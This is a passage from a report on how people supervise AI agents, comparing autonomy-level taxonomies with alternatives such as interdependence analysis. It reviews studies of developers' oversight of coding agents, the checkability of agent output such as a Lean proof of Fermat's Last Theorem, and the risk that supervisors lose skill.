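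The Board also thought that military planners had misread the original scale. Sheridan had offered it as a way to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners treated each level as a harder engineering goal than the last. According to the Board, they then built functions to reach the next level and neglected the displays and tools that operators needed. The resulting systems coped badly with surprises, and the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

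The Board's figures on unmanned aircraft show how large those staffs had become. The services had planned for 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The Predator drone collected so much data that the number of analysts had to rise by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. These figures do not establish that levels were to blame, because the Board also describes how the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had rushed unfinished systems into use, and it does not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not.

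The Board still supported automation. It thought the military was making too little use of proven technology, and estimated that automatic take-off and landing could save 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs.

### Three views instead of one number

In place of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine each system from three points of view.

| View | What designers examine | Refund example |
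|---|---|---|
| Cognitive echelon | Which decisions belong to each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander, and whether a person or a computer makes them | The clerk judges single refunds, her team leader watches for patterns, and a manager sets the policy |
| Mission timeline | How the division of work changes between phases and when something unexpected happens | The clerk takes more of the decisions after a sale or when the warehouse records fail |
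| Trade space | What an improvement in one respect costs in another | Faster payment pleases customers but leaves less time to stop errors |

The trade-space view covers five tensions, two of which bear directly on supervision. A system that performs best in expected conditions may adapt poorly to new ones, and a system that follows its plan efficiently may not detect that the plan no longer fits. The other three are between central and local control, close-up and overall views of a situation, and short-term and long-term goals. For each tension, the Board lists warning signs, such as occasional surprising breakdowns or training costs higher than the developer promised.

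The view by rank may be the most useful for a supervisor. Automating individual refunds reduces the clerk's work but may increase the team leader's, because patterns of error become more important when nobody reads each case. A level assigned to the agent, or even to the clerk's role, can fail to reflect that shift.

The framework has weaknesses too. The Board called it a candidate for others to refine and did not report testing it. A manager who used it to decide how many people to hire would have to estimate the work at each rank and in each phase, which takes much longer than looking up a level.

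### Airlines and drilling engineers

Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation as a rigid hierarchy. After using these policies in training and in flight, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote this finding from a 2013 report by Abbott, McKenney and Railsback for a working group on flight-deck automation.

Levels were difficult to use in aviation because pilots choose automatic features separately. The autopilot can fly the aircraft, the flight director shows the pilot what to do, the autothrottle controls engine power, and the flight management system handles the route. If each can be on or off, there are 16 combinations. A pilot who flies by hand with the autothrottle on has different tasks from one who uses the autopilot and controls engine power manually, but neither is clearly using more automation. The airlines revised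 their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

This is better practical evidence than a theoretical objection, because the airlines had a reason to make their original policies work. But "several" airlines may be a small share of the industry, and the finding is about how well the levels fitted the equipment, so it doesn't establish that pilots flew more safely afterwards. Dropping the levels also places more responsibility on pilots, who need to know what each combination will and won't do.

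Oil-drilling engineers rejected levels at an earlier stage. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, reviewed Sheridan and Verplank's scale and a later one by Endsley and Kaber. A group working on drilling automation had discussed the idea at its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that the engineers considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

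Silence in a workshop is weak evidence, and the account comes from two prominent critics of levels. The engineers also wanted help with design, which is a more demanding use of levels than describing a finished product. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves accept that practitioners are divided, since the car industry had adopted levels while these groups were turning away from them.

### Interdependence analysis

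A designer who stops using levels needs another way to work out what people must do. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed one, called interdependence analysis, for people working with robots. It starts from the idea that people and machines often depend on each other within a task, so assigning the whole task to one of them leaves out much of the work.

The designer first divides the job into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and information each requires. She then rates how well one party, the performer, could do each task, and whether the other, the helper, could assist. The performer may be able to do the task alone, do it alone but not fully reliably, contribute but need help, or be unable to do it. The helper may be able to make the work faster, make it more reliable, give help the performer can't do without, or give no help at all. Finally, the designer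 works out what each party needs to see, predict and influence for the help to work. A table for the refund agent might look like this.

| Task | The agent as performer | The clerk as helper | What the clerk needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the order record | Can do it alone | No useful help | Nothing |
| Confirm that the goods came back | Less than fully reliable, because warehouse records are sometimes wrong | Can make it more reliable by calling the warehouse | The record that the agent used, and the time of its last update |
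| Apply the refund policy | Less than fully reliable on unwritten exceptions | Can make it more reliable | The rule that the agent applied, and a way to correct it |
| Recognise a forged receipt | Can compare details but needs help | Essential | The receipt itself, and training in common forgeries |
| Pay the customer | Can do it alone | Can stop a wrong payment, but only during a hold | A queue of held payments, and the authority to stop one |

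In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the clerk might be an approver. A designer who knew only that might build a screen showing the agent's decision, with buttons to approve or refuse it. As the table shows, the clerk could then stop a payment but couldn't see the receipt or the age of the warehouse record, so she would have little basis for deciding which payments to stop.

The designer then repeats the exercise with the roles reversed. The clerk might judge every receipt herself while the agent points out details that differ from genuine ones. She would make more of the decisions, but she would also stay in practice. By comparing the two arrangements, the retailer can see a choice that a single level for the agent would not show.

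The table still has no column for time. It shows that the clerk's help with forged receipts is essential, but not whether she will need to check two receipts a day or fifty. At three minutes each, that could mean six minutes of work or two and a half hours. The retailer would have to add to the table the number of cases, the time each check takes and the deadline for acting on it. The ratings also depend on the designer's judgement, and a designer who wrongly decides that the agent can recognise forgeries alone will give the clerk no way to help. The designer also has to review the table whenever the agent's model or tools change.

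Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the thinking behind this method. He argues that computers are not teammates or partners, and that designing them as if they were obscures human responsibility. He also rejects one-dimensional levels, including SAE's, because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and control on separate scales, and thinks designers of systems for complex, poorly understood tasks should aim for a high degree of both. A surgical robot, for example, can automate fine movements while giving the surgeon more precise control. He makes an exception for devices such as airbags, which must act before anyone could intervene.

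The retailer can use the table without settling whether the agent is a teammate. The table can list what the agent and the clerk can each do and what the clerk needs to see. Shneiderman's second scale is also useful because it reminds designers to ask what the clerk can change. But using that control still takes effort, since the clerk has to read a refund decision before she can tell whether to correct it.

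### The case for a common language

Levels have lasted in driving because they help people with different jobs talk about the same systems. SAE designed J3016 for lawyers, journalists and the public as well as engineers. Its purposes include clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers decide which systems a rule should cover. A legislature can write a rule for levels 3 to 5 without naming every product, so it need not rewrite the rule when a new model appears. None of the more detailed alternatives is as convenient a shorthand.

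The industry has also put much work into this vocabulary. SAE International calls J3016 the industry's most-cited reference for driving automation capabilities, and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) applies levels to heavy vehicles too. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how successive editions changed to reflect and support what people in the field were learning. If every company replaced the levels with its own categories, regulators would find it harder to compare products and learn from accidents across the industry.

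A shared term is less helpful if people misunderstand it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016, amid concern about whether it is clear and can accommodate new technology. People learn about the levels partly through the media, so many drivers may know a system's level number without knowing what it requires of them. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of partly automated vehicles, many of whom were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system was on. The survey's researchers thought these owners might not have understood that they still had to pay attention.

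A common vocabulary also cannot replace safety rules. J3016 contains none, so governments have to write their own. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems.

A retailer buying a refund agent could benefit from similar shorthand. If the supplier says the agent is equivalent to level 2, the retailer knows that a clerk must check every decision and can set aside five hours a day for the checks. If the supplier says it is equivalent to level 3, the supplier is promising that the agent will ask for help whenever it needs it. The retailer can test that promise before signing by running the agent on a few hundred old cases and counting how many of its wrong decisions it refers to the clerk.

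## How closely do people watch the agents they supervise?

A supplier can tell the retailer that its refund agent needs constant checking, but the clerk decides how much she actually checks. Researchers have begun to study how people who supervise agents behave. Nearly all the evidence comes from software developers, who adopted agents early and can test an agent's work by running the code.

### One product, several jobs

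The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and the service through which other businesses use its models. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users can turn on auto-approval to let it work without asking, and can interrupt it at any time.

| | New users | Experienced users |
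|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions so far) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may also have grown to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work.

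Users of this product therefore have different supervisory jobs. Someone who approves each action makes many small decisions, but she can take her time because the agent waits for her. Someone who uses auto-approval makes none of those decisions and must spot mistakes while the agent is working or find them afterwards. The first user resembles an approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme and the second an observer, although the second can redirect the agent as well as stop it. A level assigned to Claude Code would be the same for both users. Even the role doesn't show how closely someone supervises, because one approver may read every command while another clicks "yes" without looking.

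### Do experienced users supervise better or check less?

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy. New users check actions in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases), which suggests that these users were following the work.

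The same figures could also mean that users are paying less attention. A request for approval makes the user at least glance at the screen, and auto-approval removes that request. Interrupting doesn't always require close attention. In 17 per cent of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and a person can often notice a stalled agent without reading its work.

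Interruptions can rise while people intervene less overall. Suppose a new user refuses an action in six turns out of 100 and interrupts the agent in another five, making 11 interventions in total. An experienced user with auto-approval has nothing to refuse and interrupts in nine turns out of 100, making nine interventions in total.

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many each group let through. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. If those tasks produced 1.8 times as many mistakes, interruptions would rise from 5 to 9 per cent without users being any more watchful. The two averages also cover all interactive sessions, so we can't tell whether the people who turned on auto-approval were the ones who interrupted.

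The experienced users may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic published the comparison on 18 February 2026 and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The default setting also encourages new users to approve each action, so part of the later change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences.

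The data from other businesses suggest that people check harder work less. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical. Claude made these classifications, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also could not detect checks that a business carried out later.

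Agents can make up for some of this by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and its questions outnumbered users' interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. That may be right, but the data don't show that these approvals are useless, and Anthropic sells a product that is more convenient without them.

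### What developers do while the agent works

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents in real time. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and some found it easier to restart the agent than to correct it. Experienced users who interrupt their agents may therefore not be monitoring them closely.

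They talked most about reviewing the finished work, where they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The researchers see such shortcuts as a necessary response to having too much material to manage, not as laziness. Their sample limits how far the findings apply, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. The interviewees also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching the agents less important.

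For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers instead of relying only on the developers' memories. The participants worked with their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud, and then drew diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers compared these diagrams with Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The researchers had to add a stage called "Wait", in which the agent works while the developer does something else. One participant said they might do other work or just watch YouTube.

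Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit discussions. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning, 74 about waiting, and only 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what developers write about, not how they spend their time. Many developers described putting more effort into the plan so that they could leave the agent alone, and some had other agents review the code or watch for stalled agents.

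Waiting is safe if nothing takes effect until the developer has reviewed it, but risky if the agent's actions take effect at once, as the retailer's payments do. The study recorded what developers did but not how well it worked, so it doesn't establish which habits catch the most errors. Participants also knew they were being watched and saw Sheridan's stages before they drew their own.

### Where checking breaks down

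The laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues did measure how often people fixed defects in an agent's code. Each of its 36 participants completed six short programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results.

They had not simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required checks, but many of these efforts failed at a later step:

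| Step | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

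Participants gave no sign of knowing when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

Visible activity was a poor guide to attention. When people fixed a defect, they spent about 62 per cent of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. A manager who counted how often a supervisor clicked or interrupted the agent could therefore mistake busyness for careful checking. However, the tasks were short and artificial, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

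### More thought but less effort

A different display can change how supervision feels even when the agent stays the same. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers the same coding agent and three programming tasks, each building on the last. Eight used an ordinary chat window, and the other eight also had a diagram of the project that marked the parts the agent was changing. Afterwards, everyone rated their workload from 0 to 6 on an adapted NASA-TLX questionnaire.

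The diagram group reported slightly more mental demand than the other group, with a median of 2.0 against 1.5, but less effort, with a median of 1.0 against 1.5. Chou and colleagues measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which pairs every diagram user with every member of the other group. It is the share of pairs in which the diagram user gave the higher rating, minus the share in which the diagram user gave the lower one. Delta was +0.14 for mental demand and −0.38 for effort. Eight people in each group make 64 pairs, so +0.14 means that diagram users gave the higher rating in only nine more pairs than they gave the lower one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

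If the pattern is real, the diagram may have made people think more about the project while making the work less of a struggle. An organisation that measured supervision by averaging all the workload ratings could miss both changes.

More thought did not clearly improve understanding. On a test of the features they had built, the diagram group scored a median of 6.0 out of 16 and the chat group 5.5. The diagram group kept a steadier pace, taking 0.4 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 4.5 minutes longer for the chat group. That was one of the clearest differences in the study, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. All eight diagram users said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

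### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that inattention of this kind feeds on itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent produces more material than a person can follow and keeps asking for permission. The person develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying attention to what she approves.
2. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and loses the skill she needs to judge it.
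3. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of the agent. Careless approvals then reward plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful supervision harder still.

They summarise the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The new studies support part of the first step. They show that people, including experienced developers and those who feel confident, approve work they have not checked properly. But Mitchell and colleagues cite other sources on approval fatigue and do not measure it themselves. None of these studies followed people through a long series of approvals to see whether they became less careful. The rise in auto-approval could mean that users are tired of the requests, trust the agent or have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic reports in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so fatigue has time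 to build up.

There is less evidence for the second step. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported "getting rusty" at coding, but nobody tested this. In the experiment, participants improved with practice, fixing 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising what they found. However, some had begun to suspect a trap, and the experiment lasted only one session, so it cannot show what happens over months of routine work. The studies did not examine the third step.

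Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent needs people to authorise its actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The improvement in the second round suggests that people can adapt when somebody tells them what they missed, but many supervisors never find out. For example, a clerk who approves a forged receipt may never learn that it was forged.

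### Twice the output, but no larger share reversed

If supervision collapsed when people had too much to check, a sharp rise in output should lead to more bad work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where this might have happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

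| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer more than doubled. Reversals per developer also rose, but more slowly, so the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest of the increase AI caused.

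The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. To keep up, the company gave much of the reviewing to software and let some changes through with automatic approval. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Some of these approvals may have been given without careful reading, but a reviewer can also read a good change carefully and have nothing to add.

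People commented on more pull requests after the change, although the percentage that received comments fell. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

These results are evidence against the claim that more output overwhelms reviewers and makes quality collapse, but they don't show that the new arrangement is as safe as the old one. Reversals don't capture defects that appear slowly or code that becomes hard to maintain, and people may find fewer problems when they read less of the code. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they did not measure how tired or stretched the reviewers felt.

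### What predicts attention better than level?

No study has directly compared autonomy level with other predictors of how closely people watch an agent. But attention varied widely among people using the same agent or product, so something other than the agent's autonomy level must explain much of the difference.

**Volume of output** has the broadest evidence, though none of it comes from experiments. The evidence includes the company that He and colleagues studied and a second study of 224 organisations with public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that colleagues at these organisations reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The typical review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. For people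 running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. How much a person submits may therefore matter more than whether AI helped to write it. But colleagues were already reviewing less of these people's work in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, when the rate was only about 50 per cent.

There is moderate evidence linking **experience** to how people supervise agents, but the kind of experience matters. People who had spent more time with Claude Code supervised it differently, though it is unclear whether they supervised it better. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers,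 so the exact percentages are uncertain.

**Stakes** come up repeatedly in interviews, but no experiment covered here varied them. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* read and approved every line of code for a large shared system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A participant in the laboratory study said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious. People may not be as careful as they expect to be, and they can misjudge what is at stake. For example, a clerk may approve a series of $20 refunds that together amount to a large fraud.

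**A recent failure** may briefly make people more attentive. Participants in the same experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect needs further testing. If it is confirmed, the supervisor of a reliable refund agent would see few of the failures that keep her alert.

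**The interface** has the weakest direct evidence, because the only experiment had 16 participants and tested a set of features all at once. Default settings probably matter too, since a new Claude Code user has to approve each action unless she changes them. But the interface is the easiest of these features for an organisation to change. The retailer could test two versions of the clerk's screen with the same agent within a week.

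## What must a supervisor know to judge an agent's work?

The clerk needs to know what a forged receipt looks like, even if a better screen shows her the receipt. She must understand the task well enough to tell a right decision from a wrong one. She also needs to know how the agent fails so that she can look in the right places, because its mistakes may not resemble a person's. For example, it might never misread a date and yet accept any receipt with the right layout. Finally, she must be able to decide refunds herself, at a workable pace, if the agent stops.

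People can have one of these skills without the others. The engineer who set up the agent may know its weaknesses but not the refund policy. A team leader who last decided a refund request five years ago may still recognise a bad decision but take twice as long to make a good one.

The main taxonomies mention these skills mostly by implication.

| Taxonomy | Knowledge of the task | Knowledge of how the system fails | Ability to take over |
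|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Loss of skill is a risk from level 1 | Over-trust is a risk from level 2 | Not specified |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Implied at A.3, where the principal helps with critical decisions | Not specified | Required at A.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | A consultant supplies expertise | Not specified | A collaborator can take control |
| SAE's J3016 | Assumes a person who can drive | Implied at level 2, where the driver must see when to intervene | Required up to level 3 |
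| Koopman's driving categories | Limits supervised automation to what ordinary drivers can manage | Test drivers expect the car to misbehave | Test drivers have special training |

Koopman comes closest to setting a standard of skill, but only for people who test cars. The other four don't specify how skilled the person must be or how to assess that skill.

General familiarity with AI may not teach people how a particular agent fails. Experience with AI agents did not detectably help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had trained in AI literacy. The clerk would probably learn more from a list of the refund agent's own past mistakes, though it would go out of date whenever the retailer changed the model.

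### Why a better agent can be harder to judge

As an agent improves, the supervisor's own answer becomes a poorer test of its work. Suppose the clerk, working alone, would decide 95% of cases correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. The table shows what happens when they disagree about approving a refund.

| In 1,000 cases | Agent with 96% accuracy | Agent with 99.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
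| Clerk right, agent wrong | 38 | About 4 |
| Agent right, clerk wrong | 48 | About 50 |

The clerk's opinion is nearly as good as the first agent's. If she overruled the second agent whenever she disagreed with it, she would introduce about 50 errors and remove only four. To improve on that agent, she needs either more skill or evidence it lacked, such as what she learns by phoning the warehouse.

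A supervisor who checks an agent's work against an expert's solution can mark a correct answer wrong if that solution contains an error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research calculations from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no hints, got 49 of the final answers right. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of those cases.

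These specialists had chosen the problems, knew the field and had already worked out an answer. Most supervisors have none of those advantages, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The specialists also found their own errors because the agent's answers differed from theirs, so nobody would have had a reason to recheck a mistake that both had made.

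Some of the agents' own errors were easier to spot than others. Two weaker models applied formulas for five dimensions to a problem in four, which an expert would notice at once. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler mistakes, such as taking its starting data from a relevant paper when the question specified different data. But this contrast rests on very few cases. With web access, Opus failed on only four problems, and one of those failures was easy to spot because Opus produced no valid answer.

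A larger audit also found that a "wrong" mark can be unreliable. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-examine questions from six physics benchmarks. For the three benchmarks based on public sources, the audit covered questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question, the reference answer or the grading was at fault in 148 of 152 cases, and the model was at fault in the other four. Many of these faults were unrelated to human expertise. One grading program gave no marks for P/(3√6) because its answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

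Supervisors can also fail to benefit from an agent that is better than they are. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial used an old model, and it doesn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may not have been able to tell when the model's judgement was better than their own.

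### Checking without redoing the work

A more capable agent does not necessarily need a more skilled supervisor if its work is easy to check. Checkability is how easily a person or tool can confirm that an output is correct without redoing the work. It depends on the kind of output and the tools available, so it can vary widely between agents at the same level of autonomy.

Mathematical proofs show how much difference a tool can make to checking work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days in August 2026. They used Lean, a language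 that makes every step explicit enough for a program to verify. Reading the proof's roughly 13 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 450 days.

Nobody has to read it all to know that the theorem is true. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run, and people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the agents high-level instructions. A supervisor who wants to rely on the result needs to confirm three things:

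1. **The statement is the right one.** A comparison program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.
2. **The proof has no hidden assumptions.** It uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.
3. **The checking program is sound.** Two independent external checkers also accepted the proof.

The supervisor can ignore the 29,511 theorems that lead up to the result. The agents proposed some false statements, and other agents caught several of them early. A false statement they missed would have wasted time, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

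The supervisor therefore needs to understand one line of Lean and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's theorem, the line and definitions involve only whole numbers and powers. A theorem about newly invented objects would be harder to judge, because an expert would have to confirm that the formal definitions matched what mathematicians meant.

This kind of checking also doesn't enable the supervisor to take over. If the agents had stopped on the sixth day, someone who could read only the final statement could not have finished the proof. The proof may not teach mathematicians much either. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Anthropic itself thinks that formal proofs should not replace explanations that people can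 understand.

Physics calculations are harder to check than formal proofs. A program can compare a number with a reference answer, but somebody has to produce that answer. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid.

Suppose the retailer gives a team of agents the same freedom, and the same 11 days, to write a 90-page memo on whether its refund rules comply with consumer law in twelve countries. A program can confirm that the cases in the memo exist and that the quotations are accurate, but not that the agents have included every important case or that a court would apply a ruling about cars to clothes. The retailer's lawyer will notice a missing case only if she already knows it or repeats the research. If the memo also recommends entering a thirteenth country, even an expert may have to wait years to find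 out whether that was good advice. The lawyer and the Fermat team would have almost the same role on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the lawyer would need to know far more about the subject.

Organisations can make some work easier to check. The retailer could have its payment system reject any refund that lacks a warehouse scan of the returned parcel. The clerk would no longer need to check whether parcels had been returned, but she would need to know how often the scans were wrong.

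### Do people lose skill when AI does the work?

The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that could become cancer while software highlights suspicious spots on the video. Researchers can measure how often doctors who are used to the software find growths without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that detection fell. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) did not.

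| Study | Design | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Four Polish centres; 19 experienced doctors; records from three months before and after AI arrived | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of 1,443 procedures |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Three Norwegian clinics; 13 doctors, followed before, during and after AI use | Experienced doctors: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change was significant |
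| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | One centre over three years, with AI in half the rooms; 4,712 matched procedures | Did not decline over time |

The Polish and Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable. The Polish researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, while the Norwegian researchers counted those with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

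The Polish result may have causes other than lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so doctors may have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and within three months they may have changed their habits without losing their ability, for example by waiting for the software to highlight something. Either lost skill or changed habits would be a problem for a supervisor who has to take over without warning.

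The Norwegian study is stronger evidence because it followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it cannot rule out a loss. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The software had also not significantly improved their detection, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

In all three studies, the doctors still did the procedure themselves. In Poland, they also did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. A clerk who hands refund decisions to an agent gives up much more of the work, so these studies can't show how much skill she would lose.

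People who are still learning may be at greater risk. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", or never developing it because AI does the work that would have taught it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and they did not work significantly faster. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants who had asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

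A retailer may therefore face a bigger problem when it replaces its clerks than when it first introduces the agent. The current clerks learned to judge refunds by deciding thousands of them, while a new clerk might only ever approve the agent's decisions.

### Can a level that assumes takeover last?

A system can keep the same autonomy level for years while its supervisor's skills fade. This loss matters most at levels where she is expected to take control, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.2 or Feng and colleagues' collaborator level. Bainbridge warned that operators lose practice this way, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how it can happen even if an organisation plans for it.

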